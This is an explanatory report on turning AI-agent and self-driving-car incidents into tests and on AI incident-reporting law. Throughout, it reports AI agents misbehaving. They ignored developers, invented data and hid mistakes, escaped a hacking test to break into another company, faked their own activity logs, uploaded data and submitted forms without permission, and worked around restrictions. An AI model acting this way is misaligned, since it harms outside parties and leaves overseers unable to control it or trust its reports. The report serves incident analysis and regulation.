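Many security experts think ordinary precautions could have prevented many of these incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. The companies' own accounts offer considerable support for this view. All four Claude intrusions happened in environments built by the same outside firm. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it already used in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Evidently, it was not relying on those safeguards in its own research. The first item in its action plan is to strengthen the security of its research systems.

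Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, replied that the causes were inadequate security controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. The six incidents from September vary enough to be a reasonable test of the two explanations. The right-hand column is a rough judgement.

| What the models did | Would tighter limits on access have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Wrote instructions to themselves, including to ignore developers | No |
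| Tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data | No |
| Searched for other people's exposed credentials, then made up earnings figures they could not find | The search, but not the invention |
| Uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user | Yes |
| Swapped requests and answers between training runs that should have been separate | Yes |
| Passed a workbook to one another through public websites, despite orders to use only local files | Yes |

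The security experts appear to be right about half of the cases and partly right about one other. Limits on access keep a model's mistakes away from outsiders, but they do not make the model honest about its work. A customer who receives invented earnings figures is harmed even if there is no security breach.

Access limits also have to loosen once a model is in use. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so no configuration mistake was to blame. One of the four intrusions that did begin with such a mistake worries Anthropic mainly because the model then went to great lengths to put a malicious package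 into a public library from which most Python software is installed.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The company is changing its training to reduce this and has revised its testing process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Blocking the model from submitting any real form during testing would have prevented both the visa applications and the false tip. A customer who wants an agent to file forms can't use that block and has to rely on the model to recognise which forms it should not submit.

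## Turning records into tests and training data

A developer that wants its model to recognise which forms to leave alone needs many examples of that situation, some for training and others for testing. Most experience with turning records into such examples comes from driving, where researchers build simulations from crash reports.

### From a crash report to a test

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) reconstructs a typical crash. A Volkswagen Beetle was heading west on a two-lane road on a dry, cloudy day. The driver of an oncoming Chevrolet reportedly fell asleep, drifted across the centre line and hit the front of the Beetle. A helicopter took the Beetle's driver to a trauma centre. A company might want to know what its automated car would have done in the Beetle's place.

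Its engineers first extract the road layout (a straight road with one lane each way) and the movements (a car crossing into the oncoming lane). They rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the driving software control the Beetle. Then they repeat the run with different speeds, distances and weather, and score each run by whether the cars collide and how hard.

The written summary has enough detail to recreate the road and the cars' movements, but it doesn't give their speeds or how far apart they were when the Chevrolet crossed the line. Whether anyone could have avoided the crash depends largely on these details. If both cars were doing 50 mph, the drivers would have had four seconds to react if the drift began when the cars were 180 metres apart, but only one second if it began at 45 metres. When a report gives no speed, the software that Safa and colleagues built assumes about 10 metres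 per second (22 mph), which is probably too slow for a crash that required a helicopter.

| Step | What a police report or company narrative can usually support | What needs recordings from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | The place, lanes and type of junction, with a map for the rest | Parked cars, cones and other temporary objects |
| Movements | Broad categories, such as "turning left" | The exact path of each road user |
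| Timing | The order of events, sometimes an estimated speed | Speeds and distances at each moment |
| Replacing a driver | Which vehicle to replace | What the original car's sensors detected |
| Varying the scene | A realistic situation to start from | Realistic limits for the variations |
| Scoring | Whether and where the vehicles hit each other | A precise impact speed to compare with |

Narratives of automated-vehicle crashes tend to contain the same coarse facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used a language model to sort such narratives into fields for each vehicle's movement, the type of junction and the damage, with no field for speed or distance.

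A company can do much more with its own logs. When a Waymo test driver takes over, engineers can start a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration, feed the software the recorded sensor data, and see what it would have done if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the simulated car soon leaves the real car's path, so a recorded car behind it may drive straight through it. The engineers then have to simulate the other driver's reaction too.

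### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Experts can learn more from official records if they add physical evidence. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues requested the files on all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area. They received usable material on 92. This material included police reports and, where these existed, photographs, witness statements, surveillance footage and data from the cars' event recorders. An outside engineering firm worked out how the vehicles had moved, without knowing that Waymo would use the results.

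Some roles, such as motorcyclist and lorry driver, were unsuitable, as were roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace.

If software that keeps to the speed limit replaces a driver who was speeding, it reaches the junction late and there is no conflict to test. The researchers therefore timed each run so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. They started the software-driven vehicle far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, and had the other vehicle continue without braking or swerving. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

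The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move. It also avoided 32 of the 39 in which it replaced the driver who had to respond. Four of the other seven became less severe. In one of those four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. The remaining three were unchanged, because another car hit Waymo's from behind.

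The perfect score is the less informative of the two because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned into a gap that was too small, and Waymo designs its software not to do these things. A record of human crashes contains human mistakes, so it would not have included a car that misreads a construction zone or drags a pedestrian. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may crash in ways that human drivers do not.

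The 39 responses are a fairer test, though drivers in fatal crashes are a low standard for comparison. Waymo later used the same crashes to compare its software with a reference model of human reactions.

### Letting language models do the reconstruction

Expert reconstruction is slow, so researchers now give much of the work to language models. In *TRACE* (2026), Salsabil and Elbaum turned 52 of 100 random reports from NHTSA's crash database into working simulations. Of the rest, 17 failed because the software could not handle bridges, tunnels or other changes in height, 18 because the report was incomplete or its location made no sense, and 13 because the simulated cars did not collide.

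For each of the 52 successes, the crash had to happen within 5 metres of the reported place, each car had to take the impact within 60 degrees of the reported point, and the cars had to be turning or going straight as reported. These conditions mostly check how each scenario ends. A language model estimated the starting positions by working backwards from the impact, but many approaches could lead to the same impact, some with time to brake and others without. Salsabil and Elbaum have made the scenarios public for others to use as tests.

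Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) went further in *Txt2Sce* and tested a driving system. They collected 387 automated-vehicle crash reports from California's DMV, removed rear-end collisions and grouped similar cases, which left 33 starting scenarios. A language model identified the other road users' positions correctly 87.8% of the time and their actions 90.2% of the time, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. All 33 scenarios ran, and 31 matched the original reports.

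Software then changed the weather, speeds, vehicles and obstacles to produce 4,373 variants. The researchers ran 1,832 of them with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours:

| Behaviour | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky or unnatural motion | 1,143 | 64% |
| Failure to reach the goal or stop in the right place | 223 | 12% |
| Failure to start | 185 | 10% |
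| Collision | 179 | 10% |
| Misread signal or obstacle | 58 | 3% |

About one run in ten ended in a collision. There must be far fewer separate faults than collisions, since one fault in the code can cause a crash in many variants. Ji and colleagues traced some of the behaviours to specific defects in Autoware. The starting scenarios were all sunny, but nearly three-quarters of the collisions happened in rain or fog, so the variations added a good deal that was not in the reports.

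The rear-end collisions that Ji and colleagues left out made up more than half of the reports and may have included cases of needless braking.

A simulation can also reproduce a known failure without testing whether the driving software would have avoided it. Safa and colleagues compared 50 of their language model's scene descriptions with handwritten ones and found the model 97% to 100% accurate, depending on the type of information. When Autoware drove in the resulting scenes, it broke the same traffic rules as the original drivers. But in one crash the driver's brakes had failed, and the scenario forced Autoware into the junction in the same way.

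Coverage is also uneven. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes an attempt to generate scenarios for 16 of NHTSA's 37 standard crash types, chosen because public driving data could express them. The attempt produced valid scenarios for 11 types, which account for 46.9% of all crashes.

### Using real crashes to make invented ones realistic

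A simulator can produce collisions without any records, but many of them are of little use for deciding what to fix, because the driving system could not have avoided them. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), language models invented situations meant to make a driving system crash. The system could have avoided between 40% and 84% of the resulting collisions, depending on the set-up.

Even a few real crashes can improve on this. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a small library of crashes with known trajectories, taken from a study that recorded everyday driving. For each ordinary traffic scene, the software found a similar real crash and steered the simulated vehicles towards the same pattern. The simulated drivers braked in the last seconds, as drivers in real crashes usually do, whereas those in two rival methods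 kept accelerating into the conflict.

The result was more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios, which showed differences in ability among five driving programs more clearly than ordinary traffic did. This is probably the most promising use of a small record, but it requires trajectory data, which most shared crash reports lack.

### How a dangerous test can still give a failure rate

A test set full of crashes exaggerates how often a car crashes. Importance weighting can remove this bias by giving each crash the weight p/q, where p is the probability of its situation on the road and q is the probability of that situation in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

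Suppose another driver runs a red light in 1 of every 10,000 real junction crossings. Engineers make it happen in half of their 1,000 simulated crossings:

| | Another driver runs the light | Nobody runs the light |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real crossings (p) | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of simulated crossings (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a crash (p/q) | 0.0002 | About 2 |
| Simulated crossings | 500 | 500 |
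| Crashes | 50 | 0 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.01 | 0 |

The raw crash rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The weighted rate is 0.01 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 crossings. But a single crash in the right-hand column would have raised the estimate about 200-fold, to 1 in 500. The method saves work only if the engineers have correctly guessed where crashes are likely.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic around a simulated automated car and decide when another driver should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Otherwise, the traffic behaved as it does in recordings of ordinary driving.

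In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs of 400 metres, so 234 million runs produced about 37 crashes. In the more dangerous traffic, it crashed 3.21 times per 1,000 runs, and 3.15 million runs produced about 10,000 crashes. To correct for the added danger, the researchers counted each of these crashes as roughly one 20,000th of a crash on average. After this weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes, within the precision of the test. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the dangerous traffic.

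They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. It took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, instead of more than 20 million on each.

Feng and colleagues could calculate the weights because they controlled q and had estimated p from recordings of ordinary traffic. The editors of an incident database know neither p nor q, because they lack figures for exposure and underreporting. Peng and colleagues matched the mix of crash types in their test set to national statistics, which makes the set more representative of crashes but does not provide a crash rate per mile.

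### Whether training on failures improves driving

There is less evidence for using failures in training than for using them in testing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car partly by predicting what would happen next and penalising it whenever the prediction included a near miss or a collision. This version did better than one without the predictions. A survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), cites work in which researchers automatically searched for situations where a driving system failed, then made the system safer by adding those situations to its training examples.

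In both cases the failures were simulated, so neither result shows that training on reports of real crashes would help. Feng and colleagues give a better reason to expect that it might. They trained two copies of the same network to cause an automated car to crash. One learned from everything that happened in the simulation and made no progress, because the uneventful moments drowned out the useful ones. The other learned only from the moments when a crash was possible, 0.7% of the total, and became good at the task.

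The network in that experiment was learning to cause crashes. A network learning to prevent them presumably faces the same obstacle, but Feng and colleagues left training on their near misses for later work.

Training on too many dangerous situations can also make a system overcautious. A car trained on junctions where half the other drivers run red lights might learn to stop at every green light. Developers therefore need to mix in ordinary driving or apply weights in training as well, and check that the car has not become so cautious that other drivers run into it.

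### Turning an AI agent's incident into a test

The steps are much the same for an AI agent as for a car. To turn the visa applications into a test, engineers would build a practice website with a form that fails to load, and a second website that looks like the real one. They would give the model the original instructions and tools, and record whether it submitted anything to the second site. They could vary the type of form, the error message and how clearly the instructions told the model to stay on the practice site. Running each version a few hundred times would show how often the model makes the mistake.

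If every new model has to take this test before release, it is a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. Reconstructing an agent's failure should often be easier than reconstructing a car crash, because the log of the agent's run can contain nearly all the text the model received. Engineers can start a new model from the point just before the original one went wrong. But the new model may open a page that the old one never visited, and engineers then have to invent that page, much as Waymo has to invent the reactions of other drivers.

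An outsider who has only the public description of an incident can build a rougher version of the test. A phrase like "a sensitive form" can suggest a test, but the outsider can't use it to reproduce the wording or the sequence of steps that led the model to submit the form.

Developers can also build tests from ordinary use by taking a random sample of past conversations, removing the model's last answer, having a new model write its own, and grading the result. Because the sample is random, the share of bad answers estimates the failure rate for that kind of use. For rare failures, developers can include more of the conversations that look risky and weight the results as described above. The method requires users' data, which limits who can use it and what they can publish. Past conversations also don't fully predict future use, since people ask a more capable model for different things.

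### Collecting failures on purpose

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test from failures without waiting for one to cause harm. They started with posts on X and Reddit about AI models' elementary mistakes, in effect an informal incident record. They used the posts to identify simple abilities the models lacked, then wrote new questions to test each one. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

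A new question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This condition is easy to meet because the models make 20 attempts at each question in total. If every model answered correctly 95% of the time and errors were independent, 64% of questions would still qualify. The rule therefore selects questions that models sometimes get wrong as well as questions they cannot answer.

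The finished exam has 544 questions in groups of four variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Developers can identify weaknesses more reliably from this result than they could have from a list of embarrassing posts. Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

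Each question was included only if some model failed it, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The same kind of selection largely explains the low early scores on Humanity's Last Exam, an older and much harder test. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

### Fixing the case instead of the cause

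Suppose a developer responds to the visa applications by blocking the State Department's website. The model then passes a test that replays the incident, but it may still submit a real tax return or planning application when a practice form fails, so the test result overstates how much the model has improved.

Scanlon and colleagues also warned that judging the software by their 72 crashes alone could lead engineers to fit the design too closely to them. Variants help, as long as the engineers making the fix do not see them all. Holding back whole types of situation for testing is safer still. A model that trains on visa forms and passes a test on tax forms may have memorised what to do with government forms. It is more likely to have learned to respect the limits of a task if it also stops when a practice payment page or booking system fails.

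Publishing incidents makes it harder to test models on them, because developers train language models on text from the web, which will include accounts of those incidents. A future model may recognise a broken visa form as the well-known test and behave well for that reason. The result would be too favourable, even if nobody had meant to train the model on the answer.

Test developers usually guard against memorisation by keeping questions secret. Google has published only about 20% of Humanity's First Exam, and most questions in Humanity's Last Exam are also hidden, according to Texas A&M (2026). A shared incident record could work similarly, with a public description of each failure and a set of private variants for testing. A model that does much better on the published version than on the private ones has probably memorised it. But each use of a private test reveals something about it,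 so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

### Shared records and the alternatives

Developers can also find rare failures through simulation, their private logs, and red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model fail.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident records | Real failures that surprised somebody else | Often too little detail to replay them |
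| Simulation | Thousands of variations, and rates if the natural frequencies are known | Some failures exist only in the simulator |
| Red-teaming | Can find failures before they happen in use | Limited by what the testers think of, and gives no natural rate |
| Private logs | Exact replays, with a measure of exposure | Cover one company's products, and outsiders cannot check them |

For a company with a large fleet, few sources of test scenarios are better than its own private logs. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a collection of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 250 times as many as Salsabil and Elbaum published. The scenarios come mainly from Waymo's own driving data. Waymo uses them to compare software versions, but the results need interpretation. One release that braked earlier had more simulated collisions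 than its predecessor, but Waymo concluded that the new release still met its criteria.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor real driving is sufficient by itself. Waymo's collection also includes crashes from outside databases, because even a large fleet has not encountered everything that can happen on a road.

Shared collections of driving scenarios exist. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) mentions CommonRoad, a set of benchmarks for software that plans a car's path. Ji and colleagues used a standard file format, OpenSCENARIO, so that their scenarios would run in different simulators. AI agents would need something comparable, because a test that runs only on one company's tools is of little use to other companies.

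Shared records are probably most useful to small developers, which have few logs of their own, and to independent testers, who have none. A large developer gains mainly from the occasional failure its own staff would not have thought of, and one good example may be enough to start a search for similar failures. A replayable test could help all of them more than a narrative. It would contain the instructions, the tools and the state of the system just before the failure, and could leave out the name of the organisation whose website the model reached.

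## What the law requires AI developers to report

Few current laws would provide enough information for such a test. Most require a report only after serious harm, and the report California requires can be little more than a paragraph long.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority | Only certain deception by a model |
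| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency, which administers the law | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as data connected to a serious incident |
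| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system, such as one used in critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | The national market surveillance authority | No |
| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content that the provider discovers | No fixed number of days | The competent authorities | No |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | A control incident or control near miss | None (voluntary) | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Yes |

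New York's law originally differed a good deal from California's. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two but kept New York's shorter deadline, according to the privacy association IAPP. A developer that breaks California's law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains.

### What a report contains and who sees it

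The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists nine items from the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The first report must cover the chain of events, the harm and the evidence of the model's involvement. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, with a root cause analysis that includes the inputs the model received and the safeguards that failed. An engineer could probably build a fair test from this analysis, but would have to work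 for the developer or the regulator, because the EU does not require developers to routinely share such lessons with one another.

California's reports are also confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If California's first annual report shows no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether there were no serious incidents or whether developers failed to notice or report them.

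Article 73 may not have produced any reports yet either. In January 2026, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz) said it was due to apply from August 2026. But the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists what the Commission announced for August 2, 2026: enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models and prohibited practices, and the start of the transparency rules. The list does not include high-risk systems.

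As of July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. This duty concerns what a model produces for users, so it does not clearly cover an agent that breaks into a server. Since November 2025, separate Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this duty falls mainly on the organisation whose network is affected. That organisation may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

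The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

The attack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company's systems, is a good case for comparing these definitions. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

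| Category | How the attack compares | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them | No known theft of such weights, and nobody was hurt | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The list of relevant conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, but the damage was far too small | "more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars" |
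| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Only the fourth category comes close to covering this incident. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover the faked logs. Whether the incident must be reported then depends on whether the faked logs demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. One engineer might say that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack while some of them hide the evidence clearly demonstrates such a risk, and another might reply that stealing the answers to a test is far less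 serious than causing a billion dollars in damage.

The legal research group LawAI argues in its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that no developer can make this judgement with confidence. It also questions whether SB 53 covers the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and public information does not show whether this model passed that threshold.

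Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their account of the agents' behaviour, including the faked logs. That account does not seem to have changed the state's view. In September the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The gap results from amendments to the bill, which, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

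California may now close the gap, because an executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like this one. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Did OpenAI owe the EU a report?

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says many of these terms are undefined or vague.

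Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, works through the definition and finds that only "serious harm to property" could plausibly apply. But "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. (This objection would fail in California, where SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible". There the billion-dollar minimum excludes the attack instead.)

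The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. This apparently covers breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on one, since one of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to such a breach, though neither the code nor the guidelines bind a court.

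The Act applies to models on the EU market, which raises a further difficulty because OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that drove most of the attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement is enough to bring the whole event under the Act, including the internal model's role. If only the internal model had taken part, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker.

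OpenAI probably did not have to file a report under the wording of the Act alone, but it probably did under the Commission's reading. The Commission's reading seems better for a rule meant to warn regulators about dangerous models, though a company would have a reasonable argument for the narrower one.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

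The deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that the intruders were its own agents, and it went public on July 21. Even if the attack had been reportable everywhere and all the laws had been in force, the first report would not have been due until July 23 in New York and Illinois, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 in California.

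### The EU inquiry

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had sent such requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face and Anthropic about its models' access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient.

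The Commission has confirmed only a request for information, though some accounts call it an investigation. The request does not settle whether either company broke the law or owed a report. Such requests do let the AI Office follow up when a company's account lacks detail. California's Office of Emergency Services has no equivalent power. According to LawAI, nothing in SB 53 lets the office require a technical investigation or a second report, so OpenAI could have complied with a short description even if the attack had met the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also says that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

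### What the federal government asks for

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped. It gives the example of Google's Gemini, which hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Federal officials began to demand more in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process, as Hoefer recounts. The task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), as well as models that act on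 their own. No statute clearly backs the demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents, which are significant uninstructed actions by AI agents. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share both with the three agencies.

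The Hugging Face attack fits this definition. OpenAI had told its agents to solve a hacking test, not to attack another company, and they got around the limits that were supposed to keep them offline. The definition does not require injury, physical damage or that the model was on sale in Europe. There is little room to dispute that this incident was "significant", though milder cases could be argued either way.

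If a firewall had instead stopped the agents at the edge of the test environment, SB 53 would have required no report unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, the event would have mattered only as background to a later serious incident. It would have counted as a control near miss under the federal guidance if the agents could realistically have escaped.

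Under the guidance, a developer should also preserve the evidence after an incident, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. It should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, which is sensible given a case in which agents altered their own logs.

Voluntary federal guidance could in principle become binding through California. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if the document is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the document would then violate state law if it failed to meet the document's standards. The October guidance may be hard to use this way because it lets companies decide whether to report.

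### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara, offers the most systematic set of proposals for fixing these laws. The think tank GovAI published it in September 2026. The right-hand column gives a rough estimate of what each of the brief's seven recommendations would have changed that summer.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on the Hugging Face case or a similar one |
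|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | An escape attempt that a firewall stopped would enter the record |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nobody would need to ask whether the model was on the market |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have kept its own response to the attack outside the investigators' remit |
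| Make it easier to trace agents to whoever runs them | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents they were |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could count on having the logs from May, when the first signs appeared |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to hold details back |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would have received the findings as a matter of course |

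The most urgent changes are probably the second recommendation and a reporting threshold that does not depend on injury. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into a real company, which is more than a near miss, yet the law in OpenAI's home state did not require a report. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape so far has clearly met the definition that the three states share. If a state made near misses reportable but kept its present definition of an incident, the law would add only events that almost killed someone or almost did a billion dollars in damage.

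### Should near misses be compulsory?

Industry groups objected to vague reporting duties even in the current, narrower laws. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said that California's bill contained "vague disclosure and reporting mandates", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Including near misses makes reporting duties even vaguer, because someone has to judge what might have happened.

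LawAI instead proposes listing observable events. A developer would have to report whenever a model circumvented its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, or whenever anyone gained unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm followed. These triggers are much clearer than "materially increased catastrophic risk". For near misses, however, LawAI would require developers to report only what they themselves believe matters for public safety, health or national security. LawAI argues that this creates no legal uncertainty, since a company knows what it thinks. But a regulator would find this duty very hard to enforce, because a company that did not report an event could say it had not thought the event important.

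A mechanical trigger would avoid this problem but could produce far too many reports. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million and found four intrusions. If every flagged transcript had required a report, officials would have received 2.3 million reports for each intrusion. Aviation's ASRS, at 10,000 reports a month, would need about 77 years to process all 9.2 million.

A law could limit the number of reports by requiring an individual report only if an agent got past one safeguard and another stopped it. Developers could report milder events as a quarterly total, along with the number of hours their agents had worked, so that outsiders could calculate a rate. The EU code already allows developers to report near misses as aggregate data and to group similar incidents. California's hard-braking reports for test cars show that software can record such events without anyone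 reviewing them.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a badly designed reporting scheme can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. This is a good reason to choose carefully what triggers a report, but a weaker reason to leave near misses to voluntary sharing, because reporting them as a quarterly total would not obscure the serious cases.

Short reporting deadlines still leave time for proper analysis if companies can report in stages, as they do in the EU. They don't have to give the root cause of a complicated failure within 72 hours, which nobody could do. Most near misses could wait for a quarterly filing, unless they reveal a weakness that other companies share. All four intrusions by Claude models began in test environments built by one outside firm, and its other customers would have wanted to hear about the faulty configuration at once.

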